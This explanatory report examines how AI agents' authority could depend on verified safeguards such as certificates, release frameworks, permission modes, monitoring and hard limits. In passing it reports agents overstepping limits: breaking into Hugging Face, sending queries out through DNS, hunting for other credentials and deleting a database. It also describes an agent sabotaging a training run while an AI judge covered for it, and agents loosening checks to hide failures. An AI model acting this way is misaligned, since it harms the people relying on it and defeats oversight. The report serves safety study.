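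Feng and colleagues also sketch a way to measure an agent's autonomy level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without a user. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a user joins in, at first only to approve or refuse actions and then with more and more help, until the agent reaches that rate. If the target is 90%, an agent that completes 60% of the tasks alone, 80% with an approver and 93% with a consultant would get the consultant level.

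This test measures how much help an agent needs to finish its work, so a more capable agent tends to get a higher level, even though the scheme is meant to keep autonomy separate from capability. Needing help with a task is also different from asking before doing something dangerous. The agent in the example might consult its user about sources for a report and still delete a folder without asking.

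The certificate would leave out the safeguards that distinguish the bookshop from the shoe shop. Both shops let their agents issue refunds without a clerk, so both agents would probably get the same level. A buyer would learn from the certificate how often to expect questions from the agent, but not how much money the agent could lose.

The certificate could still be useful as part of a larger argument. Feng and colleagues suggest including an autonomy case in a safety case, for example to argue that an agent is safe in a high-stakes setting because it will consult its user first. This argument would also need evidence that users give good answers. In the experiments on approval, people often agreed to dangerous actions when an agent asked. Feng and colleagues recognize this danger and leave open how to keep users from approving everything automatically.

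### Simulation-based trust certificates

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes testing an agent in simulated situations before a company deploys it. The first step is to define what the agent may do. For instance, a compliance agent at a financial firm may flag suspicious transactions and file reports on them but may not approve loans or make trades. The definition also covers the subjects the agent may deal with, the rules it must never break, the regulations that apply, and its level of autonomy.

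A program then creates tests from a structured description of the industry and its regulations. For each regulation, it produces at least one case where the agent should apply the rule and one where it should catch a violation. If a rule has a threshold, such as the $10,000 at which US banks must report a cash transaction, the program adds cases just above and below it. Other tests try to trick the agent into breaking its limits. A second AI model marks each answer as a pass or a fail:

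| Tests passed | Verdict | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Approved | The company can deploy the agent |
| 80% to just under 95% | Conditional | An authorized person must review it first |
| Under 80% | Rejected | Software blocks deployment |

A digital signature ties the certificate to exact versions of the agent's code, the model and the industry description, so a change to any of them invalidates the certificate. It also expires after a set time. Agents with more autonomy must pass more tests and meet a higher pass mark.

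At a Vietnamese bank, Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent that screened new customers alongside the normal process. It handled 27 cases correctly but failed to match two names on a UN sanctions list. Simulated tests showed that the cause was a setting that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A general test of the model's ability would probably miss this kind of error.

Tuan and Sanyal's pilot study is less encouraging. It compared four ways of writing tests for finance, insurance and healthcare in the United States and Vietnam, and produced 1,800 tests. Tests based on the industry description covered 48.3% of a checklist of 125 legal requirements. The plain method, which gives a model only the agent's role and industry, covered about 41%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Tuan and Sanyal require 95% coverage for a certificate. They also planted 25 faults in agents. Tests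 based on the industry description caught 40% of them on average, compared with 48% for the plain method, although 25 faults are too few to rank the two reliably. Both methods missed more than half the faults, so an agent could pass nearly every test and still have a serious fault.

The pass mark also has problems. Each set in the pilot contained 30 tests, so an agent needed at least 29 passes for approval. An agent that fails a tenth of the time would still get that many about 18% of the time. The pass mark also treats all failures equally, so an agent that passed 96 of 100 tests would be approved even if the four failures all involved sending customer data to a stranger. Hsu and colleagues avoid this in their reliability profiles by letting some failures block a profile regardless of the average.

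Tuan and Sanyal have tried out the method of writing and grading tests, but the software that would run the simulations and block deployment is still only a design. Most of their tests check how the agent behaves, not whether a bank's systems would refuse a forbidden trade.

### AIUC-1

Companies can already buy a certificate for an agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, publishes a standard, AIUC-1, that covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann.

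The AIUC-1 assessment covers both the agent and the controls around it. The accounting firm Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation as an AIUC-1 auditor, describes reviewing the live system's code, settings and logs, then testing it with thousands of hostile prompts. The controls include logging the agent's processes and actions to support investigations, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. AIUC-1 is therefore closer to a check on safeguards than an autonomy certificate is.

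The certificate lasts 12 months, and the agent must undergo technical tests at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from Fin, a company that sells a customer service agent. AIUC also updates the standard every quarter. The tests are much more frequent than the yearly certificate under the Market Access Rule, but a company that changes its agent every week would release about 13 versions between tests. Under Tuan and Sanyal's rule, each version would need a new certificate, which might be feasible with automatic tests but hardly with a visit from an auditor.

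The company that wants the certificate pays for the work, as with most commercial certification. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while an outside auditor such as Schellman collects evidence about the company's controls. BSI, the British standards organization, now also audits operational controls for the scheme. Before the audit, AIUC staff help the applicant find and close gaps, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that contributed to the standard. The whole process typically takes four to eight weeks.

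An assessor that helps an applicant prepare and then judges the result has a reason to be lenient. The outside auditors reduce this risk for the controls they examine, but AIUC itself runs the attacks on the agent. AIUC's insurance business may give it a reason to be strict, because insurers lose money when an agent they cover causes harm. In aviation, by contrast, the FAA decides whether an airline qualifies and does not earn more by approving it.

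A buyer also needs to know what the certificate covers. If the bookshop bought a certified customer service agent, the assessors would have examined the seller's product and controls, but would not have tested the shop's own refund limit or tried to restore its database. The shop would still have to do both before letting the agent act alone.

### Logging and human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires some safeguards by law. Article 12 covers logs and Article 14 covers human oversight, and both apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system usually falls into this category because the Act lists its use, such as choosing job applicants, deciding who gets credit, grading students or certain kinds of police work. The category also includes AI used as a safety component in some regulated products, such as medical devices. An agent that rejects job applicants would normally be high-risk,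 while one that handles refunds for a bookshop would not, even if both ran on the same model.

The EU had planned to apply these duties from August 2026 but postponed them. They will apply to the listed uses from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028.

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people recognize when the system has become risky or has changed substantially, and let them monitor it in use. Other articles require the system's supplier and the organization using it to keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use and the identity of the people who checked the result.

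Article 14 requires suppliers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The measures must suit the risks, the setting and the system's autonomy, so an agent that acts alone needs stronger oversight than one that only gives advice. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely with a button or a similar procedure. The Act does not require a person to approve every action, but two people must generally confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it.

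These duties rely on other safeguards that the two articles do not specify, and Article 14 sets no limit on how long a problem may go unnoticed. A recruiter's agent with a complete log and a working stop button could still send 1,000 rejections overnight before anyone checked them. The recruiter could prevent this by holding the emails until a person had reviewed a sample, or by limiting how many the agent may send in an hour.

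For most of the listed uses, the supplier assesses its own system and signs a declaration that it complies. Outside assessors help assess some biometric systems and many regulated products. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. Authorities can order a company to correct or withdraw a system, and breaches of these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher for a large company. Most systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, so an agent that gets a new model every few months may not stay exempt for long.

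## What AI companies require

The EU's rules for high-risk systems won't cover the bookshop's refund agent, so most of the rules for it come from the company that made it. AI companies have three kinds of rules. Release frameworks set requirements that a company must meet before it offers a powerful new model to the public, and sometimes before it continues training one. Permission settings determine what a customer's agent may do without asking. Internal rules apply to the agents a company tests or uses for its own work.

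Release frameworks address catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The loss of PocketOS's database was far below that threshold, so such a framework would not have prevented it. In ordinary use, permission settings and the customer's own controls matter more.

### How a capability threshold works

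A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. The bookshop could set its threshold at being able to find the password to the database's hosting account. If a test shows that an agent can do this, then before the agent starts work, the shop has to put its backups in a separate account and check that they survive a deletion. The shop doesn't need the separate account for an agent that can't find the password.

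OpenAI has a longer procedure. Before a release, it uses the best harness available to run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests. This lets it estimate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper testing. If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report lists the ways it could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each, how well that safeguard works and the risk that remains. The group recommends whether to release the model, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

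Under this kind of rule, a more capable model needs better safeguards than a weaker one to get the same freedom.

The weak point is measuring capability, because a company that wrongly places a model below the threshold never has to apply the stronger safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on judgments more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a sabotage risk report much like the one its policy required above the threshold. This was a sensible response to a doubtful measurement, but the threshold did not require it, and Anthropic published the report under a separate commitment.

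### Three release frameworks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, sets four thresholds. Two concern help with chemical and biological weapons, and a third concerns automated research. The fourth covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and is the most relevant to agents. A system crosses this threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is at least moderately able to pursue goals and deceive people, so that serious sabotage is plausible. Only the third condition is a capability, so a system could cross the threshold without any change to its model if the company gave it more access.

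Above this threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Developers would probably support this argument with restrictions on what agents can access, code review, monitoring, and tests of the agents' abilities and behavior. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee it.

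Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from 2023, was stricter than the current one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

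Under its current policy, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the threshold for automated research. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead and needs time to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it needs time to match their safeguards. If Anthropic is in a close race with even one careless competitor, it does not promise a delay, although it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

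Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that competitors already pose. Outside review is mandatory if the trust asks for it, or if a report covers a model above the automated research threshold and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside check on whether it followed its main procedures, but the check does not assess whether the results were safe.

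OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains its two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, so it needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open unprecedented new routes, so it also needs safeguards during development. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would meet the Critical standard.

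OpenAI uses the term "safeguard" for more than controls outside the model. In a Safeguards Report, OpenAI may address the risk of a misaligned model by arguing that people and programs oversee the model effectively, or that the system gives the model no means of causing harm. It may also argue that the model can't act alone, has good values or reliably follows instructions. These last three arguments are about the model itself, so OpenAI could meet part of the requirement with evidence that the model behaves well in tests.

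*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, objects that the framework isn't much of a commitment because it doesn't say how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If it required 95% confidence that a safeguard fails less than 1% of the time, testers would know they needed about 300 tests without a failure. The framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, judge that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the other developer.

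Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on April 17, 2026, identifies "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose severe risks without further precautions. The company describes checking for these levels throughout a model's life, planning in advance how to reduce the risks, and involving outsiders "where required or appropriate". An analysis in the Frontier Risk newsletter, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the new version as an improvement, partly because of its higher security standard. But it says the new governance section is thin and the framework still depends on the company's own judgment.

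These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but GovAI traces parts of California's, New York's and the EU's rules on advanced AI to them. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements. It continued to base its own decisions on the Preparedness Framework.

### Permission modes as policy

Claude Code and Codex both let users choose who checks an agent's actions:

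| Who checks | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Manual approval | An approval policy that asks the user |
| A second model | Auto mode | Auto-review |
| Nobody | Bypass permissions | Full Access |

The default matters because many people never change it. On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. Large organizations initially had to turn it on, which gave their administrators time to review it. Anthropic announced in October that it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps.

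Administrators can set one mode for the whole organization, disable auto mode, and add "hard deny" rules, which the classifier enforces even if an employee explicitly asks for the action. Users' own permission rules tend to be looser. By June, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that always allows certain shell commands. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. Auto mode ignores rules that broad because they would let commands bypass the classifier.

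Anthropic based the new default largely on tests in which auto mode blocked far more of the dangerous commands than people did. It also had a commercial reason. At team and enterprise customers that adopted auto mode, the people who used it submitted about 25% more code changes, though busier programmers may have been more likely to choose it.

The default depends on the customer's subscription, not their safeguards. If the bookshop and the shoe shop had the same plan, both would start in auto mode, even though only the bookshop has tested its backups. Anthropic can test its own classifier but can't easily tell whether a customer could restore a deleted database, so the customer has to check that before choosing a mode.

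### OpenAI's rules after July 2026

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company did not monitor the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) sets a broader rule. Monitoring is now mandatory whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The rule still has a capability threshold, but it would probably have covered the model mainly responsible for the July incident, because that model was about the size of Sol.

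Classifiers first inspect the model's internal activity at every token, a small piece of text that the model produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any readable reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, staff investigated an alert and let the evaluation continue. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

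OpenAI has also built a faster way to stop agents. *Control Room* describes a system of the same name that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The system cuts off the model where it runs, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a stop function. If Control Room fails, the models stop too.

If the alert and the decision each took the full 30 minutes, agents working at the rate recorded at Hugging Face on July 11 would take about 320 more actions before they stopped, compared with some 17,600 in the actual attack. This assumes that the monitor detects the problem.

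A smaller incident on September 20 tested the new arrangements. An agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot through the system that looks up internet addresses. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours, far longer than the 30 minutes allowed for a decision on the most serious alerts. It then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated. In July it had restarted after two days, before it understood the cause.

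### Astra and the Critical threshold

On August 7, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. It moved Astra into more secure environments and extended monitoring to all of the model's tool use. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that Astra-class models' share of OpenAI's computing fell 59.2% in the following week, while allocations to other models rose 17.2%.

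OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that the model met the threshold. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The Preparedness Framework says to halt development at this point until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements. This complied with the framework if those requirements counted as the Critical standard, and OpenAI itself judged whether they did. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. In August it was still planning the update, and it assessed Astra under the 2025 version.

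OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, goes further than the framework by arguing that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. OpenAI treats a full safety case as something to work toward, because new abilities may bring behavior that nobody predicted.

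### More access at each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. During research, the model trains without internet access, and OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It does not yet trust alignment (training a model to behave as intended) to prevent harm by itself. Research can also involve unusually large groups of agents, such as the 10,000 that OpenAI assembled to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow.

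Employees then start using the model for ordinary work, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Isolation protects much less at this stage, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. It monitors all internal tool use, and employees who use Codex must have Auto-review on by default. Public release brings many more users, including some who try to misuse the model, so OpenAI adds testing beforehand and investigates suspicious accounts afterward.

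The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. This comes closer than a release framework to tying authority to evidence, because the same model gains access to more systems as it passes reviews. OpenAI conducts the reviews itself, and they also rely on the model's behavior in tests.

The rules of all three kinds differ in what sets them off and in how much happens automatically:

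| Rule | What triggers it | Safeguards named | Who verifies them | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's release framework | A dangerous ability, or heavy reliance with wide access | Filters, access controls, monitoring, logs | Anthropic's executives; outsiders in some cases | Anthropic reports departures from its stated practice |
| OpenAI's release framework | High or Critical capability | Controls against misuse, misalignment and theft of the model | The Safety Advisory Group; outsiders when OpenAI chooses | OpenAI reviews whether the safeguards are still sufficient |
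| Google DeepMind's release framework | A critical capability level | A plan prepared in advance, and security measures | Mainly Google DeepMind | Largely up to the company |
| Claude Code's auto mode | An action that no fixed rule settles | A classifier and "deny" rules | Anthropic, with outside testers | After repeated blocks, the user approves actions again |
| Codex's Auto-review | A risky action | A second model | OpenAI; Trajectory Labs tested it for Anthropic | The action goes back to the user |
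| OpenAI's internal monitoring | Tool use by a model at Sol's level or above | Isolation, monitoring, Control Room | OpenAI's own teams | Staff pause the work unless they can rule out a serious problem |

Under the AI companies' release frameworks, a broken safeguard leads to a report or a review, and the model can remain in use meanwhile. An airline whose engines shut down too often is also investigated first, but a regulator can reduce what the airline is allowed to do. AI companies' own employees decide whether to restrict the models their companies sell.

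### A thousand agents in sandboxes

In November 2026, Anthropic reported that a much larger team of agents had written a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without human direction (Martin and colleagues, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. One agent led 999 others, and the team finished in 28.7 hours. The first such proof, in September, had taken dozens of agents and a researcher 11 days. The comparison is not exact, because the new team had a better model and started with 47 smaller results from the earlier proof.

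Each agent had its own sandbox, on a separate virtual machine with no internet access. The agent could reach only a gateway outside the sandbox, which passed requests to the model, a shared store of proof files, and a database where the agents claimed tasks and left notes. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran. A separate offline monitor reviewed everything the agents did. It could reveal a problem but was not designed to block an action in advance.

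These checks were stricter than auto mode's, which skip ordinary file edits. They also had to be automatic, because even if each agent took only one action a minute, the team would have taken about 1.7 million actions, far too many for people to approve.

Mathematics suits this arrangement unusually well because the agents needed nothing from the internet, a program could check each proof, and a bad file could be thrown away without affecting anyone outside. The bookshop's agent, by contrast, cannot refund a customer from inside such a sandbox. The experiment is good evidence that agents can do ambitious work in strict isolation, but a finished proof does not show that the sandboxes would have contained agents that tried to escape.

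### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, would require its models to put human control ahead of capability, autonomy and finishing a task. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

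The agent at PocketOS looked for another credential when its own failed, which an agent that followed the code would not have done. But the code describes what a model should do, and Microsoft would need behavioral tests to find out whether a model does it. A company would still need a way to stop an agent that didn't stop when told to. Control Room is one such method, and it doesn't require the model's cooperation.

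### Two proposals for the whole industry

Anthropic says it can't follow all its own recommendations unless its competitors do too. In November 2026, leaders of two AI companies proposed limits that would apply to every leading developer.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Although he opposes a general pause, he would also require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would leave time to find problems that the first tests missed, but it would not itself be evidence that any safeguard works.

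David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests, for example by making it too expensive for new competitors to comply. The concern is reasonable, since outside tests and resident evaluators would burden a small developer more than Anthropic. Anthropic's own policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work, but whether the law did so would depend on which companies it covered. Even if Sacks is right, the proposed checks might still make powerful models safer.

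Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a different proposal on November 30. As The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) describes it, AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and revise them over time. A company could pass a limit only by showing that it had adequate safeguards. The proposal works like an industry-wide capability threshold, so it also requires a good measure of capability and someone to decide which safeguards are adequate.

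They suggested Pachocki's idea of using perplexity as the measure. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better prediction. A model that gives each actual next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives each a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's perplexity figures on December 4 and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to manipulate, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. A further problem for agents is that perplexity measures the model without its harness, and the same model can do much better in one harness than in another.

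## Should authority depend on verified safeguards?

A measure of capability such as perplexity, however accurate, could not tell the bookshop whether its backups work. The argument for tying an agent's authority to verified safeguards has four premises:

1. The harm to expect from an agent depends on what stops or undoes its errors, as well as on how often it makes them.
2. Safeguards can reduce that harm enough to matter.
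3. People can verify that they do.
4. Tests of capability do not supply the same information.

If all four premises are true, anyone who grants authority without checking the safeguards is ignoring facts that could change the decision. The premises don't determine how much authority a given safeguard justifies. Tuan and Sanyal, for example, present their stricter tests for more autonomous agents as a design rule, not a theorem.

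### The expected-harm formula

A simple formula shows how errors and safeguards combine:

Expected harm = *p*(1 − *c*)(1 − *r*)*H*

Here *p* is the chance that the agent attempts a harmful action during a task, and *c* is the chance that something stops it. If nothing does, *H* is the size of the harm and *r* is the share of it that people later undo. The last column of the table assumes that *H* is $10,000:

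| Agent | *p* | *c* | *r* | Expected harm per task | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, no safeguards | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.001*H* | $10 |
| Error-prone, good safeguards | 1% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.0002*H* | $2 |
| Error-prone, poor safeguards | 1% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.005*H* | $50 |

The error-prone agent makes ten times as many mistakes as the reliable one. With good safeguards it does a fifth as much harm as the reliable agent, but with poor ones it does five times as much. It is safer whenever (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*) is below 0.1, where *c* is the share of harmful actions the checks stop and *r* is the share of the remaining harm people can undo. The checks must stop more than half of the harmful actions if people can undo 80% of the harm, and more than 90% if people can undo none of it.

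*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) similarly multiplies the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations. The paper leaves the result out of its overall reliability score because averaging could hide the danger of an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic the other 1%. Averages can also mislead about *r*. Suppose 99 of the bookshop's 100 mistakes are $100 pricing errors that the staff reverse, and the other is a leaked customer list that costs $100,000. The staff have undone 99% of the mistakes but only 9% of the harm.

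One objection is that developers could reduce *p* until the other terms stop mattering. Rabanser and colleagues consider a version of this, that sufficiently capable models will also be reliable, and reply that this is certain only at perfect accuracy. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, one of general research tasks and one of simulated airline customer service, running each model five times on each task. Agents that could do a task often failed when they repeated it. Over that period, reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. The study used one harness per benchmark, and newer models may do better.

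The objection still holds for some jobs. If *p* fell to 0.01%, the agent without safeguards would cause $1 of expected harm per task, less than the error-prone agent with good safeguards would. But if a mistake could cost $10 million, the same agent without safeguards would cause $1,000 of expected harm per task.

### Why safeguards may stop less as agents improve

A value of *c* measured with one agent may be too high for a more capable one. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) distinguishes agents that defeat a control from agents that misuse access they already have. A more capable agent can be more likely to succeed at either, since it can find more flaws in a sandbox and more ways to misuse a permission.

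DeBardeleben warns that a sufficiently capable system may also learn to manipulate the people or programs that review it. Using a second model as the reviewer may not help if it has the same dispositions as the first. DeBardeleben cites Anthropic experiments, run in simulation, in which an agent sabotaged a training run it objected to. The AI judge reviewing the record shared the objection and declined to report the sabotage.

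*c* can also fall for a harmless reason. Suppose a check stops every clumsy harmful action and misses every subtle one. The table compares three models over 10,000 tasks:

| Model | Clumsy attempts | Subtle attempts | *p* | *c* | Attempts that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 90 | 10 | 1% | 0.9 | 10 |
| Newer, fewer clumsy mistakes | 10 | 10 | 0.2% | 0.5 | 10 |
| Newer, evades the check | 0 | 20 | 0.2% | 0 | 20 |

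With the first of the newer models, *c* drops sharply but the same number of harmful actions get through, because the only mistakes the model stopped making were the ones that were easy to catch. With the model that evades the check, twice as many get through even though *p* is 80% lower than for the older model. A company that tracked only errors, or only the share its checks caught, would misjudge at least one of these upgrades. It needs to measure how many harmful actions get through with each new model.

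Simple limits, such as the one on refunds, are less likely to weaken as agents improve, but a more capable agent could still break into the payment system, as OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July. The second premise therefore holds only if we count just those safeguards that someone has tested against an agent at least as capable as the one they will restrain. Capability still matters to the decision because it affects *c*.

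### Whether anyone can verify enough

Tests give weak assurance about rare disasters. If a check catches every harmful action in about 3,000 tests, that supports a claim that it misses no more than 0.1% of them. But if the agent attempts a harmful action in 1% of tasks, and each one that gets through could cost $10 million, a 0.1% miss rate still means $100 of expected harm per task. Few companies could run enough tests to show that the miss rate is much lower.

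For some limits, a proof can replace part of the testing. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) describe an authorization system in which the user sets a ceiling on what an agent may affect. They prove that the agent cannot exceed this ceiling, even if its memory, tools or instructions change, as long as four conditions hold. At the bookshop, these would be that every refund goes through the payment system, the payment system correctly determines what each request will do, no subagent receives more authority than the owner allowed, and the agent cannot alter the payment system.

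An engineer can check these conditions by examining the payment system, without predicting how the agent will behave. The proof does not cover faults in the enforcing software, so that software still needs testing. It also does not show that the customer deserves a refund that falls within the ceiling.

An owner could therefore reasonably grant more authority to an agent constrained by a hard limit than to one monitored by a classifier with a good test score. Either way, the owner must have anticipated the harm. DeBardeleben points out that such controls cannot compensate for a badly underestimated risk.

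### What capability tests leave out

Capability tests do give some information about safety. In Rabanser and colleagues' customer service tasks, the most capable model from each company broke the fewest rules. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, so the result matters to a shop. Zhiping Zhang and colleagues found that task success did not predict whether agents overstepped their authority, but they compared four leading models, while Rabanser and colleagues compared models released over two years. That difference may explain the apparent conflict. Replacing a 2024 model with a 2026 one would probably reduce *p*, even if success rates can't separate the best current models.

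A success rate doesn't measure how bad the failures are. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks. One occasionally misnames a folder, while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

Some tests also omit behavior that matters for autonomy. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) examined twelve benchmarks for agents that analyze satellite images in disasters. Nine did not test whether an agent declines to answer when it should, and none reported how uncertain its products were. The paper concludes that current evidence supports only assistive roles, such as finding images or drafting a flood map for an analyst to edit.

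Better benchmarks could fill these gaps and give a good estimate of *p*. But *c* and *r* also depend on the people and systems around the model, which a test of the model alone does not cover.

### The infrastructure view

DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, reaches a similar conclusion by asking why people trust human operators. A scientist who loosens a check to make a failed simulation look successful risks a job and a reputation, and knows this beforehand. An agent has no job or reputation to lose. Its developers can retrain it or shut it down after a failure, but the people and institutions responsible for it bear the consequences. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry.

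An agent asked to fix a failed physics simulation could make the program finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or switching off the diagnostic that reported the problem. Either change would hide evidence that the scientists need. Better training may make the agent less likely to do this, and legal liability may make the laboratory more careful, but a safeguard still has to stop the change before it takes effect.

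DeBardeleben would therefore often govern agents like critical infrastructure. One program proposes a change and another, with different information or a different task, reviews it. A gate holds sensitive changes for approval, and the program that carries them out can work only in a restricted area. Later, an auditor looks for gradual drift, such as a series of reasonable-looking steps that together widen the agent's access. DeBardeleben suggests that a weaker model whose changes wait in a staging queue for review may be safer than a stronger one with direct access and sparse logs. This is the same comparison as in the expected-harm table, but DeBardeleben argues the point without measuring it.

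DeBardeleben partly accepts the complaint that this is ordinary operations safety under a new name. For most companies that is an advantage, because their engineers already know how to restrict permissions and test rollbacks.

### Competence and track record

Employers give people more freedom as they prove themselves, and agents could earn it the same way. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) proposes increasing an agent's autonomy in stages as it demonstrates reliability, alignment and operational safety. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says that trust in a person or system usually depends on insight into their intentions and abilities, whether from direct checks, a track record or both.

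Withholding autonomy also makes an agent less useful. Anthropic concluded from its study of agent use that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* notes that an agent that stops at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful. The expected-harm formula leaves out the benefit of autonomy. If letting the agent act alone saves $5 of a clerk's time per task, the error-prone agent with good safeguards is worth using because its expected harm is $2, but the reliable agent without safeguards is not, because its expected harm is $10. An agent without safeguards would be worth using if it were reliable enough to cause only $1 of expected harm.

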